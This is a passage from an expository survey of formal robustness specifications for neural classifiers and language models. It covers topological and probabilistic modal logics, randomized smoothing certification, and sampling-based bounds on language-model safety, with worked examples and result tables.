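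### Robust without any training

Hornischer's own objection is that the reading is too weak. For example, a network might take an image and return the probability it assigns to the image showing a stop sign, with the classifier outputting "yes" if that probability is above 0.9 and "no" otherwise. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. If an image gets 0.93, there is some ε > 0 such that every image within ε of it gets a probability that differs by less than 0.03 and is therefore above 0.9.

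Every "yes" is therefore robust. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights. It even applies to the network that got no test image right when Salvatore and colleagues attacked it, because wherever one label has strictly the highest score, every change within some smaller distance leaves it the highest.

The answer "no" is not robust because of how the threshold is written. If the space is connected and the classifier gives both answers, some image must be borderline. Because "yes" is robust, this image must get a "no". It has a score of exactly 0.9, and images arbitrarily close to it get a "yes". If the programmer had written "at least 0.9" instead of "above 0.9", then "no" would be robust and "yes" would not. It is hard to believe that trustworthiness could depend on this choice, which may never affect an image that anyone sees.

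This reading is even weaker on a real computer. Stored images usually have 256 grey levels, so two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. If ε is smaller than this, each stored image is similar only to itself, and every behaviour of every classifier is robust, including "no". Hornischer observes that requiring ε to be at least some useful size leads back to a fixed distance and its problems.

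Another remedy is to record how large ε can be. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) defines the robustness radius of an input as the largest ε that works there. On the line from 0 to 9, the radius at an input x below 4.5 is 4.5 − x, which averages 2.25. A second model might switch between "2" and another answer every 0.01. As long as it answers "2" on an open set, p → □p is valid for it too, but its average radius is about 0.0025. Hornischer mentions such an average as a possible measure of trustworthiness. The average distinguishes the two models, which the formula does not, but it is a number rather than a sentence that is true or false at an input.

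### What people cannot tell apart

One can also change the topology, which is the choice of which sets count as open. Hornischer suggests that the topology that matches human judgments of similarity may have fewer open sets than the one based on pixel values, in which case "yes" would no longer automatically be robust.

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, builds a topology from pairs of inputs that a person cannot tell apart, and requires a classifier to give both inputs in each pair the same label. If a classifier meets this requirement, its classes have no boundaries in this topology.

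But for some tasks no such classifier exists. According to Weber's law, people notice a difference in the strength of a stimulus only if it exceeds a certain percentage. If the limit for the brightness of lamps is 2%, then a series of unnoticeable 1% steps leads from a dim lamp to a bright one. Any classifier that calls some lamps dim and others bright must therefore give different labels to two lamps that look the same. This is the chain from Theorem 1, with the limit of human perception in place of ε. Basing similarity on human perception therefore does not avoid triviality if a model has to give the same label to any two inputs that look the same.

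### Clear cases and the conditional ⇒

Pichler and Tagliaferri, whose logic appeared in July 2026, also object that the usual topology makes too many models robust. In their logic, a person marks the inputs that are clear cases of a label, and these marks, rather than any distance, determine which sets are open.

Their logic accepts any topology. In a topology, the empty set and the whole space are open, and so are the overlap of any two open sets and the union of any number of them. The formula ℛφ is true at s when some open set contains s and φ holds at every point of that set. This is the definition of □φ with a different choice of open sets, so □ can still be used for ℛ.

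They add a conditional, φ ⇒ ψ, read as "φ robustly implies ψ". It is true when two conditions hold:

- The interior of ‖φ‖ is not empty, so the model shows φ robustly on at least one input.
- The model shows ψ on every input in that interior.

For example, we would expect a robust "8" to have two closed circles. The ordinary conditional 8 → two circles is too strict, since someone may write an 8 without quite closing the upper loop. The formula 8 ⇒ two circles allows such an image, provided the model's answer "8" is not robust on it.

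Without the first condition, a behaviour with no robust instances would robustly imply everything, even a contradiction. The condition ensures that such a behaviour robustly implies nothing, not even itself, so φ ⇒ φ is true exactly when E□φ is. Countermodels can therefore be written as ¬φ → (¬φ ⇒ ¬φ). The condition also blocks an inference that is valid for the ordinary conditional. For example, 8 ⇒ two circles does not entail (8 ∧ smudged) ⇒ two circles, because a smudged 8 may have no robust instances.

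The conditional adds no expressive power. Pichler and Tagliaferri show that φ ⇒ ψ is equivalent to

E□φ ∧ A(□φ → ψ).

In the other direction, Aφ is equivalent to ⊤ ⇒ φ, where ⊤ is any tautology, because the interior of the whole space is the whole space. Their language can therefore express exactly what □, A and E can. The conditional is a short way to write a pattern that is useful for explaining a classifier.

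### Which laws the axioms capture

Pichler and Tagliaferri also give a list of axioms and rules for their language. One of the axioms is

(φ ⇒ ψ) → (φ ⇒ □ψ).

If every robust 8 has two circles, then every robust 8 robustly has two circles. This holds because the interior of ‖8‖ is open, so if it lies inside the set of images with two circles, it also lies inside that set's interior.

They prove that the system is sound and complete, meaning that one can derive a sentence from the axioms exactly when it is valid in every model on every topological space. A developer who knows that certain robust implications hold can therefore use the axioms alone to derive everything that follows from them, whatever the topology.

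The theorem is also limited to sentences that are valid in every topological space. A sentence may be valid for images with the usual pixel distance but not in every space, in which case the axioms do not prove it. Pichler and Tagliaferri stress that their proof does not cover Euclidean spaces (lists of numbers with the usual distance), which they leave for future work.

Because their language is equivalent to an older one, existing results go a long way towards an answer. For sentences with □ but without A, E or ⇒, the choice of space makes no difference. *Topological Semantics and Decidability* recalls a theorem of McKinsey and Tarski that every metric space without isolated points has the same laws, those of a logic called S4. (According to *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (2011), the logicians who introduced S4 had no intention of reasoning about space.)

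The global operators A and E can express that a space is connected. The formula Ep ∧ E¬p → E(◇p ∧ ◇¬p) is valid on the line from 0 to 9, but it fails in a space of two images that each form an open set, if p is true at only one of them. The logic of connected spaces therefore needs it as an axiom. *Spatial logic of modal mu-calculus and tangled closure operators* (2016) proves that, with this one addition, the standard axioms for □, A and E yield every formula that is valid in a given connected metric space without isolated points, such as the space of all greyscale images with 784 pixels.

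Harding and Shapirovsky extend this to a language that also has one fixed-distance operator, and find axioms for the class of all connected metric spaces. The problem is still open for several fixed distances, so there is not yet a complete set of laws for specifications that use the topological □ and also distinguish, say, resistance to changes of 0.1 from resistance to changes of 0.3.

### Eight handwritten digits

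Pichler and Tagliaferri turn a person's marks into a topology using what they call a minimal robust model. For each label, the person marks some of the inputs that have it as clear cases. The open sets are the marked sets and only those overlaps and unions that the definition of a topology requires. This avoids declaring every set open, which would make every behaviour robust. They prove that if a combination of labels is robust at some input in the minimal model, it is also robust there in every other topology in which the marked sets are open.

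Their example has eight images, five of 8s and three of 7s.

| Image | Label | Two circles | Straight line | Marked as a clear 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4, 5 | 8 | No | No | No |
| 6, 8 | 7 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | 7 | No | No | No |

The only marked set is {1, 2, 3}, so the three open sets are the empty set, {1, 2, 3} and the set of all eight images.

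- 8 ⇒ two circles is true. The interior of ‖8‖ is {1, 2, 3}, and all three images have two circles. The ordinary conditional 8 → two circles fails at images 4 and 5.
- 8 ⇒ straight line is false, because image 3 is a robust 8 without a straight line.
- 7 ⇒ straight line is false for a different reason. No open set except the empty one fits inside {6, 7, 8}, so "7" has no robust instance and robustly implies nothing.

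"Two circles" is globally robust, although nobody marked any clear cases of it. The model shows it on exactly images 1, 2 and 3, and this set is open.

The principle Countermodels fails for "two circles". The label is absent from images 4 to 8, but it is not robustly absent anywhere, because the only open set inside {4, 5, 6, 7, 8} is the empty one. On the line from 0 to 9, the principle failed only for the no-trick sentence, and only at a single point. Here it fails for an ordinary label, and all five images that lack the label, including the 7s, are borderline cases of it. This happens because the only open set containing any of these images is the whole space. In effect, image 1 counts as similar to image 7, but not the other way round.

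Pichler and Tagliaferri treat all three 7s as poor images, but the results would change if a more lenient person marked 6 and 8 as clear 7s. Then {6, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 8} would be open. "Two circles" would be robustly absent from images 6 and 8, so it would satisfy Countermodels. The principle would instead fail for its no-trick sentence, which is false at images 4, 5 and 7, a set that contains no open region. And 7 ⇒ straight line would become true, because both marked 7s have a straight line.

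### What the marks describe

In this variation, the network gives every image the same labels as before. Only a person's opinion of two images has changed, but that changes whether "7" has a robust instance. The lack of a robust instance shows only that nobody marked a clear 7, and the network might still withstand every small change to image 6. Pichler and Tagliaferri instead interpret the lack to mean that slight changes to any 7 could drastically alter its classification.

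The opposite error is more dangerous. □8 is true at image 1 because the network answers "8" on images 1, 2 and 3. If changing one pixel of image 1 made the network answer "3", □8 would still be true there, because the altered image is not among the eight images.

Pichler and Tagliaferri propose to connect the marks to the network through training. The training data would label some images "clear 8" and others just "8", and the network would learn a region for each, with the first inside the second. They offer this as a heuristic and do not test it. "Clear 8" would be one more output of the same network, so an attacker might be able to produce it too. Training also does not guarantee that every image labelled "clear 8" also gets the label "8".

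If the marks are a specification, however, they are supposed to express a person's wishes, so this is no objection to them. They let a developer require that a model recognise clear stop signs reliably while accepting errors on signs that are hard to see in a storm. Neither a fixed distance nor an arbitrarily small one can express this difference.

A verifier would then have to prove that the network satisfies the specification, and for this a list of images is not enough. Hornischer expects every set that is open according to human similarity to be open in the pixel sense too, because a sufficiently small change to the pixels should never turn a clear case into an unclear one. Three separate images in the space of all possible images do not form an open set. One remedy is to mark the surroundings of each image as well. If m is true of the marked images, the requirement is

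m → □ᵣp₈,

which means that the network answers "8" on every image less than r away from a marked one. This is ordinary local robustness, and existing tools can try to prove it for one marked image after another.

Choosing r is harder. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* notes that computing the exact robustness radius at an input is NP-complete even for standard networks, so no known method is fast in every case. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, equal to the size of the change it made, and a proof gives a lower bound. These bounds may be far apart.

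Even with a good r, the proof covers few new images, since a handwritten 8 shifted by a single pixel is usually already too far from the marked one. The learned label could help here because the network can apply it to images that nobody has marked. With k for "the network outputs *clear 8*", the requirement becomes

k → □ᵣp₈.

This closely resembles the stricter of Athavale and colleagues' two confidence requirements, with a learned label in place of a confidence threshold. It avoids being trivial in the same way, because it allows a small change to remove the label "clear 8" as long as the network still outputs "8". Their tool handles only a few hundred neurons, so proving this for a large image classifier is probably still infeasible.

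## Robustness as high probability

A fixed distance demands too much near a decision boundary, and an arbitrarily small one demands almost nothing. Hornischer's third reading looks for a middle way by letting a behaviour fail on a few similar states. Each state s now has its own probability distribution over states. Write P_s(φ) for the probability that a state drawn from this distribution shows φ. For a threshold τ, such as 0.7,

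M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if P_s(φ) > τ.

Therefore, ◇φ is true when P_s(φ) is at least 1 − τ. A borderline case of φ is a state where P_s(φ) lies between 1 − τ and τ, inclusive. Kawamoto's operator ℙ_I also expresses a probability, but over the items of one dataset, whereas here each state can have a different distribution.

### Nearby inputs and sampled outputs

For images, the distribution can give images close to s a high probability and distant ones a low probability. A common choice is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on s, whose standard deviation σ determines how far the images typically are from s. This distribution has no sharp cut-off at a distance ε.

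This reading can distinguish two models that the previous one could not, since p → □p was valid for both when any positive distance was enough. Let the inputs be real numbers, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.7. For the model that answers "2" below 4.5, the probability of "2" is 0.93 at input 3, so the answer is robust there. At 4.4 the probability is only 0.54, so the answer is not robust. For the model that switches its answer every 0.01, the probability is about 0.5 everywhere, so "2" is never robust.

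However, a high probability does not rule out an attack. A classifier might answer "2" on all but a millionth of the images around s, and an attacker who searches for an exception may still find one.

The second use concerns language models, which usually pick each next word at random from a probability distribution. A state is then a pair (x, y) of a prompt and an output. Hornischer's example is the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris", to which the model replies that Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower. Let p be "the output mentions Paris". To check whether the model mentioned Paris by luck, we ask how likely it is to mention Paris when given the same prompt again. If that probability is above τ, □p is true.

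This probability also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's responses to one prompt and saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A specification that uses □ in this way therefore has to fix the temperature.

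### Which laws fail

On the ten-input line, let each input give probability 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each neighbour. Inputs 0 and 9 have only one neighbour, so they give 3/4 to themselves. With τ = 2/3 and p for "answers 2", the values are:

| | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_s(p) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| □p | true | true | false | false |
| □¬p | false | false | true | true |

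Suppose the model also attaches the note "hard to read" to inputs 4 and 5. Call this behaviour w. At input 4, p and w each have probability 3/4, so both are robust. But the model shows both behaviours only on input 4, which has probability 1/2, so p ∧ w is not robust.

The same numbers give a counterexample to the K-axiom, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which most modal logics include. With φ = p and ψ = p ∧ w, both p → (p ∧ w) and p have probability 3/4 at input 4, but p ∧ w has only 1/2. The two premises fail on different inputs, whose combined probability of 1/2 is too high for the conclusion to count as robust.

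Factivity also fails for sampled outputs. If a language model mentions Paris in 95% of its answers to the prompt above, but not in this one, then with τ = 0.9, □p is true at this state even though p is false.

Hornischer therefore relies on the weaker form of Factivity, which consists of □φ → ◇φ and □◇φ → ◇φ. The first holds whenever τ is at least 1/2, because a probability above τ is then also at least 1 − τ. The second holds if the distributions are *τ-coherent*, meaning that if a behaviour is robust at s (s gives it a probability above τ), then s gives a probability of at most τ to the states where that behaviour is not robust.

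Coherence holds if each state assigns itself a probability of at least 1 − τ. This condition also restores full Factivity, because if s does not show φ, then s assigns the states that show φ a total probability of at most τ, so □φ is false. Factivity therefore holds on the line, where every input assigns itself at least 1/2 and the condition requires only 1/3.

Neither of the two main uses usually meets this condition. A language model is unlikely to repeat a long answer word for word, and normal noise gives any single image probability 0. The "Paris" states are still coherent, because all answers to a prompt share one distribution, so the same behaviours are robust at each answer. With normal noise, coherence can fail, for example when a behaviour is just likely enough at s but slightly too unlikely at almost every other input. The general proof still applies if the threshold is at least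 1/2, since it needs only □φ → ◇φ.

### Corollary 3

Hornischer's Corollary 3 applies the general theorem to this reading. Suppose τ is between 1/2 and 1 and there are finitely many states. If T satisfies the weaker form of Factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure, then no state is a borderline case of any φ in T, meaning that P_s(φ) is either above τ or below 1 − τ for every state s and every φ in T.

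The theorem's axioms hold on this reading because a conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts, and equivalent sentences have the same probability.

Hornischer shows that one can avoid triviality by giving up a principle. The example has two states, a and b, and τ = 2/3. The model shows p only at a, and T contains only p.

| State | Probability of a | Probability of b | p | □p | □¬p |
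|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | true | true | false |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | false | false | false |

State b is a borderline case, since p has probability 1/2 there. Factivity holds because each state assigns itself a probability of at least 1/3. Robustness holds because □p is true at a, the only state where p is true. Moore-closure holds because □¬p is true nowhere, so the no-trick sentence p ∨ □¬p is equivalent to p. Countermodels fails because p is false at b, but □¬p is not true at any state.

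For sampled outputs, Robustness and Countermodels are already hard to satisfy together. Suppose that "mentions Paris" is in T. Robustness requires that each prompt either has no possible answer that mentions Paris or gives such answers a total probability above τ. Countermodels then requires at least one prompt of the first kind, assuming that some answer leaves Paris out. But if a model mentions Paris once in a million answers to a question about cats, that one answer violates p → □p. Nazeri and colleagues note that even the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. Some sampling methods exclude very unlikely words, but making trust in the behaviour depend on a prompt's rarest answer seems too strict.

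### A change of answer without a borderline case

On the ten-input line, all four principles hold for T = {p, ⊤}, where ⊤ is any tautology:

- Factivity holds because each input gives itself enough probability.
- Robustness holds because □p is true on inputs 0 to 4, exactly where the model answers "2".
- Countermodels holds because □¬p is true on inputs 5 to 9. The tautology is never absent, so the principle requires nothing of it.
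- Moore-closure holds because p ∨ □¬p is true everywhere and is therefore equivalent to ⊤.

By Corollary 3, p is trivial, which here means only that the model never gives "2" a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The model still changes its answer between two adjacent inputs. At a fixed distance, inputs 4 and 5 were borderline cases and p could not be in T.

This works because the probability of "2" falls from 3/4 to 1/4 in one step. To avoid every borderline value, the probability has to fall by more than 2τ − 1 between consecutive inputs. This bound is 1/3 for τ = 2/3 but 0.98 for τ = 0.99. On this line, p → □p already fails at input 4 if τ is 3/4.

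If the probability of a behaviour varies continuously over a connected space, and is above τ at one input and below 1 − τ at another, then it is exactly 1/2 at some input. That input is a borderline case for every τ of at least 1/2. Under normal noise, the probability of any behaviour varies continuously. For the model that answers "2" below 4.5, with σ = 1 and τ = 2/3, the borderline cases run from about 4.07 to 4.93. Between 4.07 and 4.5 the model answers "2", but not robustly, so p is not in T. A behaviour can satisfy all four principles in such a space only if it is robust everywhere or robustly absent everywhere, which is close to the conclusion of Theorem 1.

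### Many requirements at once

The example with the note "hard to read" gets worse as the number of behaviours grows. Suppose a company has twenty requirements for a language model, each of which the model meets with probability 0.96. With τ = 0.95, it meets each one robustly. The probability that it meets all of them in the same answer depends on how the failures overlap:

| Failures of the twenty requirements | Probability that all hold |
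|---|---|
| Always occur together | 0.96 |
| Are independent | 0.44 |
| Never occur together | 0.20 |

In the last case, each requirement fails in a different 4% of answers, so 80% of answers violate at least one requirement. Someone who trusts the model on each requirement separately may wrongly assume that a typical answer meets all twenty.

In the extreme case, behaviours that are each robust cannot all occur together. Suppose a model must name a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and picks each with equal probability. For every number n, "does not answer n" has probability 0.999, so it is robust with τ = 0.99. But the model always names some number, so the conjunction of all 1,000 behaviours has probability 0.

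This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believes whatever has a probability above 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. If they also believe whatever follows from their beliefs taken together, they must conclude that no ticket will win, although they know that one will. A higher threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a lottery with enough tickets produces the same contradiction.

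One response is to accept that highly probable beliefs need not be jointly consistent. Hornischer's theorem is compatible with this. Hornischer also mentions another response, Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, and suggests developing a version of it for AI models. Roughly, it requires that a statement's probability stay high when one learns further relevant information. With a threshold of 1/2, this excludes "ticket 1 will lose". If one learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the statement's probability drops to 1/2, which is not above the threshold. If one believes only what follows from stable statements, one can combine beliefs without contradiction.

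On the ten-input line, requiring stability repairs conjunction but removes the advantage of the probabilistic reading. At input 4, the answer "2" has probability 3/4. If one learns that the drawn input is 3 or 5, this falls to 1/2, so "2" is not stable, and it does not follow from anything that is. On inputs 0 to 3, "2" has probability 1 and is stable. So if □ means "stably probable", □p is true on exactly the same inputs as at a fixed distance, and p → □p fails at 4 again.

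For language models, one would also have to decide which information is relevant, and so how finely to divide the outputs, much as one had to choose which inputs are similar. If one may learn that the output is either one particular sentence about Paris or any of the outputs that don't mention Paris, almost no behaviour would count as stable, because the single sentence has a tiny probability.

A more practical solution is to set a stricter threshold for each requirement. If each of the twenty fails with a probability below 0.0025, the probability that any fails is below 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, whether or not the failures are independent. One can also treat the conjunction as a single behaviour and test it directly.

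### Randomized smoothing

Engineers used a probabilistic kind of robustness before logicians gave it this form. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to use it to guarantee robustness within a fixed distance of an input. The method builds a second, *smoothed* classifier from any given one. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the original is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to the image.

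Suppose the original classifier answers "2" on the noisy versions of an image with a probability of at least q, where q > 1/2. The smoothed classifier then answers "2" on every image within a straight-line distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The proof looks for the worst case. Among all classifiers that answer "2" with probability q around the original image, the one most easily misled by a small shift has a flat decision boundary. If an attacker moves the image by a distance t, the probability of "2" under that classifier falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − t/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as t is less than r. For example, with σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, the radius r is about 1.16.

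In modal terms, let p mean that the original classifier answers "2" and p′ that the smoothed one does. Let □ᵣ cover all images less than r away. With τ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the sentence

□p → □ᵣp′

is valid for r = 1.16. High probability for one model thus implies robustness at a fixed distance for another. The original classifier remains as vulnerable as before, so one has to deploy the smoothed one. And p′ → □ᵣp′ is still not valid in general, because the smoothed classifier has decision boundaries too and Theorem 1 applies to them.

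Nobody can compute q exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. On 500 test photographs, their classifiers were correct and certified within a distance of 0.5 on 49%, within 1 on 37%, and within 3 on 12%. A distance of 1 is enough to move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or to change 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each. At the time, no other certification method had worked on images this large.

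Classifying an image also requires sampling, though much less. If no label is clearly ahead, the classifier abstains. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain by moving an image towards the decision boundary, a weakness shared by the classifiers that Leino and colleagues built.

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later work trained the original classifier on adversarial examples, adjusted σ, and used other kinds of noise to certify regions that are not balls. It also reports negative results indicating that smoothed models must trade accuracy for robustness. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still called smoothing the strongest certification method and its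 running time the main weakness. For language models, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that certify robustness to changes in a prompt's words or in the numbers that represent them inside the model.

### Specifications over distributions of prompts

Many requirements on language models concern a wide range of prompts, not just small changes to one. A developer may want a model to stay safe throughout a conversation, or to treat men and women alike in many contexts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for such requirements. A specification is a program that draws a random prompt, runs the model and records whether the answer was acceptable. The language repeats this a chosen number of times and computes bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer.

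One of their programs tests three-turn conversations. It uses a graph of questions that invite harmful answers, with lines connecting questions that have similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then a neighbour of that question, then a neighbour of the second one, without repeating any. The model answers all three, and a separate judge evaluates each answer. The program records a success only if all three answers are safe, so it bounds the probability that all three are safe directly, without combining three separate bounds.

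Another program tests equal treatment. It prompts a model to complete a sentence about a male engineer and the same sentence about a female engineer, after a random series of instructions designed to provoke bias. It records whether the two answers express the same attitude, and repeats the test 1,000 times. One differing pair only lowers the estimated probability that the answers express the same attitude.

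Someone has to supply the judge, which can be a list of forbidden phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their bounds are only as reliable as the judge. If the judge misclassifies a type of harmful answer as safe, increasing the sample size will not correct the error.

Sampling one answer per prompt can also miss unlikely answers. *BEAVER* instead explores a model's possible answers as a tree, always following the most probable unresolved branch. The total probability of the finished answers that meet the requirement is a lower bound on P_s(φ). The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers that violate it. Both bounds are certain and do not depend on a sample. With τ = 0.9, Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches τ, risky if the upper bound is below τ, and open otherwise. "Safe" therefore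 means that □φ holds at that prompt, except that a probability of exactly τ also counts.

They tested five models with publicly available weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. The table shows the results for toxic language.

| Model | Safe | Risky | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
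| Qwen3-30B | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Because the 300 prompts are a random sample, one can also draw a conclusion about the distribution they came from. In the privacy task, for each model, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts had a probability above 10% of making it reveal a real email address, with 95% confidence. These results combine two probabilities, one over the answers to a prompt and one over the prompts.

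The method needs access to the model's probabilities for each next word, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can only query. The tests also used answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words), because the tree grows too quickly for longer ones. Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree for harmful answers, but compute only a lower bound on the probability of such answers. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

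Chaudhary and colleagues compared the two approaches on privacy. When they sampled one answer per prompt, they bounded the probability of revealing nothing private between 0.94 and 0.99 for both models they tested. When they used *BEAVER* on each prompt, the average bounds were 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters), and 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen-3 (4 billion). The difference is partly because the sampled answers came from the models' default settings, which make unlikely words rarer. The sampling result describes the models as people normally run them, while the *BEAVER* result includes answers that different settings could bring out.

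### Three hundred prompts without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 300 prompts at random from some distribution and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. Cohen and colleagues give the general formula. After n successes and no failures, the probability of success is at least α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. For n = 300 and α = 0.05, this gives 0.990, so the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives about 1.2%.)

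This guarantee is useful and requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it permits many failures. If a model answers a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.9% means 9,000 failures a day. To establish a rate below one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million prompts without a failure.

The test can easily miss rare inputs. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000. A test of 300 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including at least one of that kind. The people who send those prompts never get an acceptable answer, even though the overall failure rate may be very low.

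The guarantee also does not cover an attacker, who chooses a prompt because the model fails on it, however rare that prompt is. Wadhwa and colleagues included known attacks in the distribution, which extends the guarantee to random attacks of those kinds, but not to the most effective one or to attacks not yet invented.

The 95% confidence also assumes that the developer tests one model once. Someone who tests twenty versions and reports only the one without failures has had twenty chances to get that result by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which selects among many candidate prompts for a model that acts as a judge, deals with this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, α falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and 300 test prompts without a failure establish only that the failure rate is below about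 2%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) similarly limits the total chance of error when it certifies several configurations of a text-generation system.

Finally, the result may not carry over to a different distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small models that answer questions about images on scenes from a driving simulator, in clear weather and in heavy rain. The table gives 95% confidence bounds on the probability of a correct answer, based on 200 scenes for each entry.

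| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Both models did worse in the rain on the first question and better on the second, so the bounds for clear weather do not show whether rain will improve or worsen performance. The correct answer to the first question was always "yes", because the road was clear. In one failure, Qwen2-VL answered that a right turn was inadvisable because of poor visibility. Chaudhary and colleagues count this as a safety failure, but a cautious driver might give the same answer.
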